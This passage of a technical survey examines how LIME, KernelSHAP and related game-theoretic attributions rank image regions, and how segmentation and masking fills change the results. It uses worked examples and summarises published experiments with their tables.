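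In a random order, whichever of the three bicycle parts comes last is credited with the full 0.60. Each part comes last a third of the time, so each has a Shapley value of 0.20. The path's Shapley value is 0.18.

The regression gives the same values. Excluding the full photograph, the weighted scores of the masked images that show region 1 add up to 0.2625, and those of the masked images that show region 4 add up to 0.2475. Multiplying the difference, 0.015, by 4/3 gives 0.02. If the three parts have equal values, the path's value is 0.02 lower, and all four values add up to 0.78, then the only solution is 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.18.

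With a very large bandwidth, LIME's coefficient for a region is the average score of the eight images that show it minus the average of the eight that hide it. Each image that shows region 1 can be paired with the one that differs only in hiding it, so region 1's coefficient is also the average change in score from showing it, taken over the eight possible sets of other visible regions. This average is called the Banzhaf value. Region 1 adds 0.60 when both other parts are visible, which happens in two of the eight sets, and nothing otherwise, so its coefficient is 0.15. The path's coefficient is again 0.18. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves that the regression gives Banzhaf values for every value function, extending a 1992 result by Hammer and Holzman for scores that are only 0 or 1 and never fall when a region appears.

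KernelSHAP ranks the bicycle parts first and large-bandwidth LIME ranks the path first, even though both used the same classifier, regions and fill, and neither result has sampling error. The rankings differ because the methods average differently over contexts of different sizes. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each size, so the complete context, with all other regions visible, counts for a quarter of the average, compared with an eighth in the Banzhaf value. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) noted that the Shapley weights and LIME's default type of weights distribute non-linear effects differently. The two methods agree when the classifier is linear.

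If instead any one of the three bicycle parts is enough for the 0.60, the part that appears first in a random order adds the whole 0.60. Each part is first a third of the time, so the Shapley values are still 0.20. For the Banzhaf value, region 1 adds the 0.60 only when both other parts are hidden, which is again two sets out of eight, so the coefficient is still 0.15.

As with the guitar, the coefficients do not show whether the classifier needs all the parts or any one of them, although covering region 1 lowers the score by 0.60 if it needs them all and by nothing if any one is enough. The constant φ₀ of large-bandwidth LIME still differs between the two cases, at −0.15 and 0.30 respectively. KernelSHAP's constant is the score of the blank picture, which is 0 in both cases.

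LIME's default bandwidth is finite, which makes a large difference with only four regions. The table gives the coefficients without sampling error or ridge penalty. Its last row adds 56 irrelevant regions, for a more typical total of 60. Irrelevant regions do not affect the Shapley or Banzhaf values of the other regions.

| Method | Each part, all three needed | Path, all three needed | Each part, any one enough | Path, any one enough |
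|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, all images | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| LIME, very large bandwidth | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| LIME, default bandwidth, 4 regions | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| LIME, default bandwidth, 60 regions | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

With four regions, LIME's default weights strongly favour nearly complete images. In those images, a part that the classifier needs makes a large difference and a redundant part makes almost none, so default LIME separates the two cases. With 60 regions, nearly all the masked images are about half hidden, so most of this advantage disappears and the path ranks first again.

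### Do the axioms make it the right measure?

Nobody disputes that the axioms lead to the Shapley value. What critics question is whether an explanation ought to satisfy them.

Additivity is the hardest axiom to motivate. In a game, it applies to people who take part in two separate ventures and collect from both. For a classifier, it has an obvious meaning when scores add, as when a system averages two networks. But it is unclear why the explanation of a sum should always be the sum of the explanations. A list of the three most important concepts is not additive, and nobody considers that a flaw.

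Defenders can reply that the proof does not need additivity. Lundberg and Lee rely on a 1985 theorem by Young, which uses a condition they call consistency. It requires that a region's value not fall if the model changes so that the region adds at least as much as before to every coalition. This condition is easier to accept than additivity, though it excludes any measure in which a region's importance also depends on what the other regions contribute.

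Symmetry does not follow from Lundberg and Lee's other conditions as they state them, although they say it does. A counterexample is the rule that reveals the regions in a single fixed order and credits each with the change it causes. This rule is efficient and consistent, but in the bicycle example, with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it gives the entire 0.60 to region 3. Symmetry therefore has to be assumed separately, though it is probably the least controversial of the assumptions.

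Efficiency matters most here because it separates the Shapley value from the Banzhaf value. Someone who wants only a ranking has no obvious need for the numbers to add up. Multiplying the Banzhaf values by a constant can also make them add up to 0.78, with 0.19 for each part and 0.22 for the path. The path still ranks first, but the rescaled values no longer satisfy additivity.

A better argument for efficiency is that it helps with concepts that extend over several regions. In the earlier example, the score depends equally on a badge in one region and a wheel that crosses three. LIME gives the wheel's parts a total of only 0.375, against 0.5 for the badge, while the Shapley values of the wheel's parts add up to 0.5 however many parts there are. Anyone who plans to add up the values of regions to score concepts therefore has a practical reason to prefer KernelSHAP, although each piece of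 the wheel still ranks below the badge.

Zhou and colleagues object to the symmetry and null player axioms when the units are single pixels. They argue that two pixels almost never contribute equally to every coalition, since a network responds to position and to neighbouring pixels. But this shows only that the symmetry axiom rarely applies, not that it gives wrong answers. They also argue that the null player axiom can give zero to every pixel of an important patch, because each is redundant while its neighbours are visible. This cannot happen, because the axiom covers a pixel only if it adds nothing to any coalition, including coalitions without its neighbours. If this held for every pixel in the patch, revealing them one by one would never change the score, so the patch would not be important.

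### What one can infer from the values

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves that complete and linear attribution methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail to improve on random guessing when someone uses them to infer how a model behaves. Completeness and linearity correspond to efficiency and additivity. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

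The theorem covers questions about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether slightly increasing one feature would raise the score. Any rule for answering such a yes-or-no question from the attribution has two worst-case rates of correct answers, one over the models for which "yes" is true and one over the models for which "no" is true. These rates cannot add up to more than 1, the same total as for a coin toss.

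The proof works by changing a model near the input and compensating elsewhere, so that the attribution stays the same. With a fixed fill, KernelSHAP's Shapley values depend only on the scores of the 2ᴹ masked images, in which each region is either intact or completely replaced. Two networks could give the same scores for all these images, and so have the same Shapley values, even if making the wheel slightly brighter raises one network's score and lowers the other's. Their gradients at the photograph would show this difference.

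SHAP satisfies its own axioms, but the theorem shows that satisfying two of them does not justify conclusions about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once, which is a different claim.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, because nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. It adds a bleaker result, that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. The bicycle example supports this proposal. If one region covers all three parts, LIME and KernelSHAP both give that region 0.60 and the path 0.18, whether the classifier needs all the parts or only one.

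The theorem is also limited to small changes, whereas people who hide regions want to know what happens when a concept is absent. The masked images are directly relevant to that question, but the bicycle example shows that the Shapley values lose part of the answer. Covering a region with a Shapley value of 0.20 could lower the score by 0.60 or not at all. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to test it. For the bicycle, that means covering region 1 and reading the score.

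A small SHAP value does not prove that a feature is irrelevant. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) examines the common practice of averaging absolute SHAP values over many inputs and discarding the features with the lowest averages. It gives an example of a function of two features, with data lying on a ring, where the first feature has a SHAP value of exactly zero at every point of the ring even though the function clearly depends on it. This can happen because SHAP mixes features from different inputs, so it also evaluates the function off the ring, where the function's values can be chosen to cancel the effect.

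They also prove that a feature is irrelevant if its Shapley values are zero for all combinations of feature values, including combinations that never occur in the data. The guarantee extends to small averages and to KernelSHAP, even when KernelSHAP approximates the true Shapley values badly. In practice, the user shuffles each column of the data before computing the averages. With images, this would mean assembling pictures from regions of different photographs. That makes sense for aligned faces, where every picture has a mouth region, but not for superpixels, which have no counterpart in other photographs.

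### Owen values: credit within groups

Some recent methods still average over orders but restrict which orders count. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, assumes that the players have already formed groups. The groups appear in random order, and the members of each group appear consecutively. When a region is added, every other group is therefore either fully present or fully absent.

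*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six players in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. Player 1's Owen value averages over eight contexts, instead of the 32 needed for the Shapley value. The reduction is much larger with several levels of groups. Zhou and colleagues calculate that 50 features in a 2 × 5 × 5 hierarchy need 4,096 evaluations, compared with 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) without the hierarchy.

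The choice of groups affects the values. Putting the three bicycle parts in one group and the path in another leaves each part at 0.20 and the path at 0.18. But suppose the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the classifier needs all three parts. If {1, 2} appears first, region 3 completes the bicycle and gets the whole 0.60. If {3, 4} appears first, region 1 or region 2 completes it. Region 3 then has a value of 0.30, regions 1 and 2 have 0.15 each, and the path has 0.18. This grouping ranks regions 1 and 2 below the path, even though they are as necessary as region 3.

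The SHAP software's Partition Explainer already computes Owen values for images, forming groups by repeatedly cutting rectangles in half regardless of what they contain. ShapBPT instead starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions for which the product of squared colour range, area and the square root of the perimeter is smallest. The merges form a tree with the whole picture at the top. ShapBPT then works down the tree, always splitting the region with the largest value so far, until it reaches its limit on classifier runs. For a balanced tree, the number of runs grows as 4 to the power of the depth, so it helps to reach the object in few cuts.

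Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on seven tasks, including classifying photographs with ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, and detecting objects, facial attributes and defects in hazelnuts. They scored the explanations with insertion and deletion curves and two measures of overlap with the object's outline. ShapBPT consistently outperformed the rectangular version and the other methods, and it beat most of them with only 100 classifier runs. Twenty people also ranked four explanations for each of four images by helpfulness. ShapBPT came first in 51% of cases, the heatmap method Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangular version in 6%.

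The comparison with rectangles is the most informative because both methods use the Owen value and differ only in their regions. It shows that regions which follow the picture's contents help, but not that the Owen value is better than the Shapley value. Scores based on object overlap and human preference also favour tidy outlines, whether or not the network uses the object.

O-Shap, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the classifier's scores to help form the groups. An edge detector divides the picture into small segments. The program then scores each segment with everything else masked and merges neighbours with similar scores. The aim is that if the classifier recognizes a dog in a segment, it also recognizes one in the larger segment that contains it. Their proof that merging guarantees this assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores. This need not be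 true of real classifiers. In the first version of the bicycle example, the three parts score 0 separately and 0.60 together.

On photographs from ImageNet-S50, a set with object outlines, O-Shap's explanations of a ResNet-50 had an average overlap of 0.34 with the object, compared with 0.28 for SHAP. On a measure based on bounding boxes, SHAP scored higher, at 0.61 to O-Shap's 0.47. O-Shap took 2.5 seconds per image and SHAP 3.7. In a comparison of image sizes, SHAP's time rose only from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds between 32 × 32 and 256 × 256 pixels, a 64-fold increase in the number of pixels. This is inconsistent with the exponential growth to which Zhou and colleagues attribute SHAP's running time, so the SHAP they timed must have been an approximation.

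### The least core: credit that respects coalitions

Nagarajan and colleagues, in work from October 2026, do not average over contexts. They study regions that help the classifier when little else is visible but hurt it in the full image. They call a region a contextual distractor if revealing it after everything else lowers the class score by at least γ. An average over contexts can still give such a region a large positive value.

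As an alternative, they use the least core, another solution from game theory. It looks for values xᵢ that add up to the score of the full photograph and satisfy

sum of xᵢ over the regions in S ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S

with the smallest possible ε ≥ 0. In other words, every coalition should receive at least what it scores by itself, up to a shortfall of ε. This limits a distractor's credit. The other regions together score at least γ more than the full photograph, so they must receive at least that higher score minus ε. At most ε − γ then remains for the distractor.

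In the bicycle example, the least core can give the same values whether the classifier needs all three parts or any one of them, so only ε distinguishes the two cases. If the classifier needs all three, ε is 0 and any division of the 0.60 among them is allowed, as long as no share is negative. A further rule is needed to pick one, and the most even choice is 0.20 each. If any one part is enough, ε is 0.40 and the only solution is again 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.18.

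To test the method, the researchers trained classifiers on pictures of dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on all the dog pictures and 30% of the cat pictures. They kept cat pictures in which the marker raised the cat logit when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when much was visible. They divided each picture into 64 patches and computed the average value of a marker patch.

| Network | Shapley | Banzhaf | Least core |
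|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 0.419 | 0.355 | −0.221 |

For ResNet-50, the marker's Shapley value is almost three times its Banzhaf value. The Shapley value gives more weight than the Banzhaf value to contexts with few visible patches, which is where the marker helps. The choice of averaging rule can therefore matter in trained networks as well as in constructed examples. In a further experiment with a family of Banzhaf-like averages, the marker's credit fell steadily as weight shifted towards images with more visible patches.

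They also looked for distractors in ordinary photographs. In a picture of a stove, the visible parts other than the fire gave a stove logit of 9.00, and adding the fire lowered it to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was 3.60 and its least-core value was 0.85. Over 354 such regions for ResNet-50, the average Shapley value was 2.34 and the average least-core value was 1.26, with the Shapley value higher in 82.5% of cases. For randomly placed regions that did not show this effect, the least-core values were slightly higher than the Shapley values, so the least core does not assign lower values everywhere.

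Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that these results describe regions chosen because they show the reversal that the theory is about. The proof also depends on one particular coalition, the complete picture without the distractor. The program cannot check all coalitions, so it uses the blank picture, the full picture and a random sample in which each patch is shown with probability 1/2. With 49 or 64 patches, this sample will almost never include the coalition that the proof needs. The lower credit for distractors in the experiments must therefore come from pictures with about half their patches hidden, and the limit of ε − γ does not apply to the computed values.

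## How image regions are drawn and removed

LIME, KernelSHAP and the least core work from scores that depend on where the boundaries between regions run and what fills a hidden region. Until someone has chosen both, the question "how much does the wheel matter?" has no definite answer. It could mean the effect of painting the wheel grey, showing the road behind it or fitting a different wheel, and the classifier may respond differently to each.

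### Superpixels, grids and named parts

SLIC, the other common superpixel algorithm, uses the same five coordinates for each pixel as Quickshift but starts from a chosen number of centres. It assigns every pixel to the nearest centre, recalculates the centres and repeats until they stop moving. Because both algorithms use only colour and position, they may put a white dog in the same superpixel as the snow behind it, or split a striped shirt into a dozen superpixels.

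A grid cuts through objects because it doesn't depend on the picture's contents, but it gives every picture the same number of regions in the same places. Regions defined by hand, such as the facial areas in the study by Doh and colleagues, also recur from picture to picture, but they suit only pictures that share a layout. On scanned pages, text-recognition software can draw a box around each piece of text.

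Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, measured how much this choice matters. They combined different regions, sampling schemes and importance formulas into more than 300 procedures and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three older networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). To grade a procedure, they hid each photograph's pixels step by step, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and subtracted the average class probability in the second run from that in the first. Some procedures used a 7 × 7 grid and others used SLIC with 49 centres, so both had about the same number of regions.

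With LIME's formula, the average grade was 17.4% for SLIC regions and 15.0% for grid cells. With KernelSHAP's formula, the averages were 17.5% and 14.6%. Changing the regions therefore changed the average grade by 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points, while changing the formula changed it by at most 0.4. These averages cover all the sampling schemes, and the two formulas' grades differed more under some schemes. With 400 randomly masked images, for example, the grade was 24.1% with LIME's formula and 22.3% with KernelSHAP's.

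All these procedures used soft boundaries, with the fill strongest at a region's centre and fading towards its edge. This let Pihlgren and Främling give each pixel an average of the importance of nearby regions, weighted by how strongly each region's mask covered that pixel. For SLIC, this raised the grades to 18.2% and 18.3%.

### Regions from Segment Anything

Segment Anything, or SAM, is a neural network that outlines objects in a picture, including kinds of object absent from its training data. Its outlines often overlap, because the same point may belong to a sleeve, a jacket and a person. LIME needs regions that don't overlap, so a program has to tidy up the outlines first. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, do this in five steps, in a method they call DSEG-LIME:

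1. Lay a grid with 32 points per side over the picture and have SAM return its masks.
2. Discard masks smaller than 500 pixels.
3. For each pair of masks, calculate the share of one that lies inside the other, and use these shares to arrange the masks in a tree with parts below wholes.
4. Keep only the top level, such as the person but not the clothing.
5. Assign every pixel that is still uncovered to the nearest mask.

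LIME then runs as usual. A user who wants more detail can request a second round, in which the program adds the parts of the most important regions, such as a car's doors and windshield, and calculates importance again. Dividing only the most important regions saves work, but the method misses small decisive parts inside low-scoring regions. It also misses anything that SAM outlines in fewer than 500 pixels, about the area of a 22 × 22 square, unless a larger mask contains it.

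Knab and colleagues compared SAM's regions with those of four conventional segmentation algorithms on 100 ImageNet photographs, with EfficientNetB4 as the classifier. They tuned the other algorithms to produce about as many regions as SAM, which made 21 on average. Each explanation consisted of up to three top regions. The table gives the results for standard LIME and ratings from a separate survey in which 87 people judged explanations of 20 of the photographs.

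| Regions | Photographs where removing the explanation changed the prediction | Photographs where the explanation alone kept the prediction | Relative size of explanation | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 72 | 77 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 | 2.59 |

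SAM has a large lead in the first column of results and almost none in the second. A likely reason is that a SAM mask often covers a whole object. Removing that region takes away all the evidence, whereas removing three superpixels of a dog leaves the rest of the dog in view. Those three superpixels are still enough for the network to recognize the dog, so an explanation that highlights them is correct but incomplete. SAM's explanations were also somewhat larger, which by itself makes a change of prediction more likely.

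The ratings show that people like whole objects, but Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not match how the model works. They also warn that SAM may do worse than traditional segmentation where finding meaningful regions takes specialist knowledge.

Kong, Gong and Wang (2024), in *LCE*, found that SAM, even when fine-tuned on medical images, did not pick out meaningful regions in breast ultrasound scans unless they told it where to search. They took these hints from two explanations of the classifier, using the brightest points of a Grad-CAM heatmap and boxes around superpixels supplied by LIME. SAM turns the hints into masks, and the method then calculates a Shapley value for each mask. The regions therefore depend on the classifier as well as the image. If both hints miss a structure that the classifier uses, SAM may never outline it, and the structure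 then gets no Shapley value.

### Nine ways to divide a scanned page

Superpixel algorithms were designed for photographs, and a printed page is mostly black marks on plain paper. In September 2026, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* reported LIME's results on such pages with nine ways of dividing them into regions. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. The researchers explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and were often confused by the network. They filled masked regions with black, fitted a linear surrogate without a ridge penalty, and used 100 to 8,000 masked pages per explanation.

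Four of the divisions were Quickshift, SLIC, text boxes alone and a plain 4 × 4 grid. The other five combined text boxes with a grid that divided the rest of the page. In the table, rank agreement is the average correlation between the region rankings from repeated runs, and surrogate fit is R². A high insertion score and a low deletion score indicate a better explanation.

| Division of the page | Rank agreement | Surrogate fit | Insertion | Deletion |
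|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, rest as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
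| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The researchers conclude that regions should match the structure of the document, but a 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the page's content, gave the most consistent rankings of all. Among the combinations, agreement fell steadily as the grid became finer, and the three finest were less consistent than SLIC even though they kept every text box intact. The number of regions therefore matters as well as their meaning. A 30 × 10 grid can add up to 300 unknown coefficients, too many to determine from 100 masked pages, and many of those cells contain nothing that affects the score, so their order is random.

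Consistency didn't guarantee a good deletion score either. The 4 × 4 grid came seventh of nine on that test, behind both superpixel methods. Quickshift's deletion score is low because the classifier's confidence collapses when almost any part of the page turns black, not because the ranking of its regions was good. Its insertion and deletion scores are almost equal, so the ranking was hardly better than a random one. Hiding and revealing regions in random order would make the two scores equal on average, because both would average over random coalitions of every size.

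By the same standard, text boxes alone did best, with a gap of 0.73 between the insertion and deletion scores. Part of this lead may arise because only the text boxes are regions in that division, so the rest of the page presumably stays visible and even the "fully masked" page shows the layout. When the researchers made the rest of the page a separate region, the surrogate fit was the best of all, but the insertion score was lower than the deletion score. A surrogate can thus predict the scores of randomly masked pages fairly well and still rank the regions badly.

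These results differ from those for photographs, where SLIC did better than a grid. But Pihlgren and Främling compared equal numbers of regions, whereas here the grid had 16 and SLIC at least 71. This experiment therefore doesn't show whether a grid with as many regions as SLIC would still be more consistent.

### A shortcut that superpixels hid

Many RVL-CDIP documents carry a printed identification code that differs between categories. Earlier research cited in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* found that classifiers often rely on these codes, which affect 25% to 50% of predictions, and that covering them lowers accuracy considerably. The research also found that standard LIME fails to reveal this reliance.

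When the researchers used text boxes as regions, LIME ranked the identification code first on 15 of the 60 pages they examined. With SLIC superpixels as regions, the code was among the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so a person who looked only at the top few superpixels would have missed it.

The comparison slightly favors the text boxes, because the researchers chose the 15 pages based on the text boxes' success. They did not report how often a code ranked highly with SLIC but not with the text boxes. Still, other studies had already established that classifiers use the codes, so the text boxes very probably revealed a real dependence.

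The researchers attribute the difference to SLIC merging the small code with the background around it, which dilutes the code's importance. The mathematics of LIME suggests instead that SLIC lowers the coefficients by splitting the code between superpixels, as with the wheel that crossed three regions. Adding blank paper to a region should not lower its coefficient unless blackening the paper has an effect of its own. On one page that the researchers show, the code did extend over several superpixels.

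### Two concepts on the same pixels

Drawing regions more accurately cannot separate two concepts that occupy the same pixels. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, give the example of a bird's wing. A network might identify the bird by the wing's shape or by its pattern, which cover the same pixels. They trained a network to sort birds into nine groups, then applied LIME and a version of SHAP made for neural networks. Both methods highlighted the bird, but neither showed which of its features mattered. Chest X-rays posed the same problem, because fluid around the lung and a collapsed lung can affect the same part of the image.

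Changing the attribution formula cannot separate two concepts that are always shown or hidden together. For example, one classifier might use only wing shape and another only wing pattern. If every masked picture shows either all of the wing or none of it, both classifiers can give the same score for every combination of visible regions. LIME, KernelSHAP and any other method that uses only those scores must then return the same explanation for both. Cutting the wing into smaller pieces rarely helps, since most pieces still contain some of both shape and pattern.

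Painting a wing-shaped region flat grey erases the wing's pattern but leaves its silhouette, so the region's importance reflects pattern more than shape. If the classifier depends on the wing's outline, an analyst who doesn't notice this will wrongly report that the wing matters little.

Sani and colleagues instead analyse named attributes that people have annotated in each picture. They feed 26 such attributes and the network's predictions into a causal discovery algorithm, which tests which attributes remain statistically linked to the prediction once others are taken into account. It also marks links that a hidden common cause could explain. Over 50 resamples of the bird data, the algorithm most consistently identified wing shape and wing pattern as possible causes. The right answer for this network is unknown, but the method passed a test on artificial pictures of bars, circles and rectangles.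 In those pictures, circles influenced both the rectangles and the outcome, so the rectangles correlated with the outcome without causing it. The algorithm detected this even though the researchers had left circles off the list of attributes. The method needs annotations for a whole set of pictures, and it describes the network's behaviour over that set rather than one prediction.

### Scoring named attributes: CLIP-LIME and CLIP-SHAP

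*CLIP-QDA* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) keeps LIME and KernelSHAP but replaces the image regions with phrases. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, scores how well each phrase on a list fits a picture. A second, simpler classifier then predicts the class from these scores alone. CLIP-LIME fits a surrogate to slightly altered lists of scores. CLIP-SHAP uses KernelSHAP to calculate each phrase's Shapley value, with the scores of the training images for comparison. The list can include "wing shape" and "wing pattern" as separate phrases, so each can have its own importance.

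The researchers tested both methods in two ways. For deletion, they replaced the scores of up to nine of the most important concepts with average values and measured the resulting accuracy, where lower is better. For detection, they counted how many concepts from a reference list were ranked among the most important. In one experiment, they trained classifiers on biased data, such as only black cats and only white cars, and the reference list was "black" and "white". In the other, which used the PASCAL-Part collection, the list contained the concepts associated with the two most probable classes.

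| Method | Deletion, cats, dogs and cars (two concept lists) | Detection, cats, dogs and cars | Deletion, PASCAL-Part (two concept lists) | Detection, PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-SHAP | 0.48 and 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.57 and 0.55 | 0.27 |
| CLIP-LIME | 0.54 and 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.73 and 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Random order | 0.83 and 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.85 and 0.90 | 0.13 |

Both methods found the colour bias far more often than chance. With PASCAL-Part's 80 concepts, CLIP-LIME's detection score was slightly below that of a random order. This is limited evidence against CLIP-LIME, because the reference list contains concepts people associate with a class, which the classifier may not use. CLIP-LIME's deletion scores on PASCAL-Part were modestly better than random.

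An attribute can affect a classifier's decision even when it is absent from the image. For a photograph that the classifier correctly labelled "person", CLIP-SHAP gave its highest value to "fuselage", and "landing gear" and "windshield" also appeared in the methods' explanations. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that scores for such absent attributes still help the classifier, presumably because a low score for "fuselage" counts against "aeroplane". A region-based explanation cannot show this, because an absent object has no pixels to hide.

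The main limitation of CLIP-LIME and CLIP-SHAP is that they explain only classifiers that work from concept scores, so they cannot show why an ordinary ResNet-50 made a prediction. The classifier built for them was more accurate than a ResNet-50 on PASCAL-Part (90% against 84%) but less accurate on ImageNet (60% against 80%). The concept names can also mislead, because CLIP's score for "wing pattern" may depend on other features of the image.

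### Two meanings of "absent"

Even with the right regions, the analyst still has to decide what absence means. The simplest answer is a fixed fill b, such as black or grey:

v(S) = f(x_S, b)

Here x_S stands for the visible pixels of coalition S, and b replaces all the others. A conditional value function instead averages the score over everything that could plausibly occupy the hidden pixels, given what is visible:

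v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X) | x_S ]

where X is the random content of the hidden part. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values in the conditional way, but image software usually substitutes a fixed fill.

The two can disagree about which concepts matter. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if it finds a wheel and 0 otherwise, and ignores the car's bonnet. Among the pictures it might be given, 90% of those that show a car's bonnet also have a wheel in the expected place, compared with 10% of all pictures.

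| Visible regions | Score with grey fill | Score with conditional fill |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bonnet only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wheel only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With grey fill, the wheel's Shapley value is 1 and the bonnet's is 0. With conditional fill, the wheel gets 0.5 and the bonnet 0.4, although the classifier never uses the bonnet. LIME with a very large bandwidth gives the same values. The bonnet gets a nonzero value under conditional fill because a visible bonnet makes a wheel likely.

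Both results are valid. The conditional version measures what can be inferred about the score from a region, while the fixed version measures how the classifier uses that region. In principle, the fixed version is therefore the better choice for finding which concepts a model relies on. Its drawback is that the classifier must score pictures unlike any it was trained on.

### Unnatural pictures

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested a ResNet-50 on a photograph of a freight car. The network gave the right class a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391, while greying out patches of the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. The larger drop probably occurred because a freight car among grey fragments was unlike anything in the training data,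 not because the background matters more to the network than the car, though the network may use the surroundings to some extent.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies a systematic form of this error called missingness bias. The researchers trained a vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of one scan, its prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. Over many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when the researchers left the central patches, where tumours are most likely, unmasked.

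They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class c on masked pictures, P′(c), and on intact ones, P(c):

bias = Σ P′(c) ln( P′(c) / P(c) )

If a network predicts "tumor" for 50% of the intact scans but only 10% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. The bias is 0 if the proportions don't change. The measure also counts some legitimate changes, since a network should predict "healthy" more often when the mask covers the tumor.

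To reduce the bias that masking introduces, MCal leaves the network unchanged and fits a linear correction to its output logits, so that the corrected prediction for a masked picture matches the original prediction for the intact one. With this correction, the regions that LIME and SHAP picked out on the brain scans were better at sustaining the prediction on their own. In many of the tests, MCal reduced the bias about as well as, or better than, retraining the network on masked pictures. However, the explanation then describes the corrected classifier instead of the original one. The correction is also fitted to restore the original prediction even when the mask has removed the tumour, which could hide some of the effect that LIME and SHAP are meant to measure.

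Some fills resemble a particular class. Kong and colleagues' ultrasound classifier gave an all-black image a 96% probability of being benign, since benign lumps look like dark blobs. With black fill, if a scan scored 0.97 for "benign", the Shapley values of its regions would add up to only 0.01, however much the classifier used the lump. The researchers switched to random noise with the same average and variance as the dataset. Noise avoids dark blobs, but no fill is neutral for every class, because the classifier's probabilities for any image must add up to one.

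Someone can also manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations by designing a model that behaves differently on unnatural masked inputs, which hides the features it normally uses.

### When the fill resembles what it replaces

A fixed fill can also fail to remove anything, as with the black corner of the handwritten digit that LIME scored as zero. *Inpainting Insights*, published in July 2026, shows that a cleverer choice of colour doesn't always help. The researchers ran LIME on a photograph that a network had labelled "band-aid" and tried eight simple fills:

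- the average colour of the region, of the whole picture or of the neighbouring regions
- black
- the median colour of the pixels or of the regions along the picture's border
- the median of the neighbouring regions' average colours, or of all regions' average colours

None of the eight ranked the band-aid first, although the network's gradients suggested that it influenced the prediction. The researchers say such failures can occur when the fill is close to the original colour or when the region's outline reveals what was there. This example is a single picture, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

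Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much information survives removal, using 1,000 photographs of birds. An Inception network classified 92.3% of the originals correctly. Accuracy fell to 26.4% when the researchers blurred the bird, 13.3% when they painted it grey, and 8.9% when an inpainter, a network that paints plausible content into a gap, replaced it with background. Random noise lowered accuracy further, to 4.4%, even though it left the bird's outline visible. Low accuracy alone therefore does not identify a good fill, because noise may confuse the network, and some birds remain recognizable from a natural background such as water. Blur is a poor fill even when it covers the whole picture, as it still left an average probability of 0.32 for the original class over 2,000 photographs.

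### Generated backgrounds

In LIME-G, Agarwal and Nguyen fill all the regions that LIME hides using the inpainter DeepFill, and leave the rest of the method unchanged. Each generated picture is, in effect, a guess at one of the pictures that the conditional value function would average over. They tested LIME-G and similar versions of two other methods on 2,000 pictures each from ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes. The explanations were about as accurate as those from the original methods, or more accurate, and were less sensitive to arbitrary settings.

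DeepFill worked well at replacing an object with background, but not at filling in the background around an object. Given only a bird, it filled the surroundings with stray feathers and beaks. This would probably be a greater problem for KernelSHAP than for LIME, because KernelSHAP relies much more on images with nearly everything removed.

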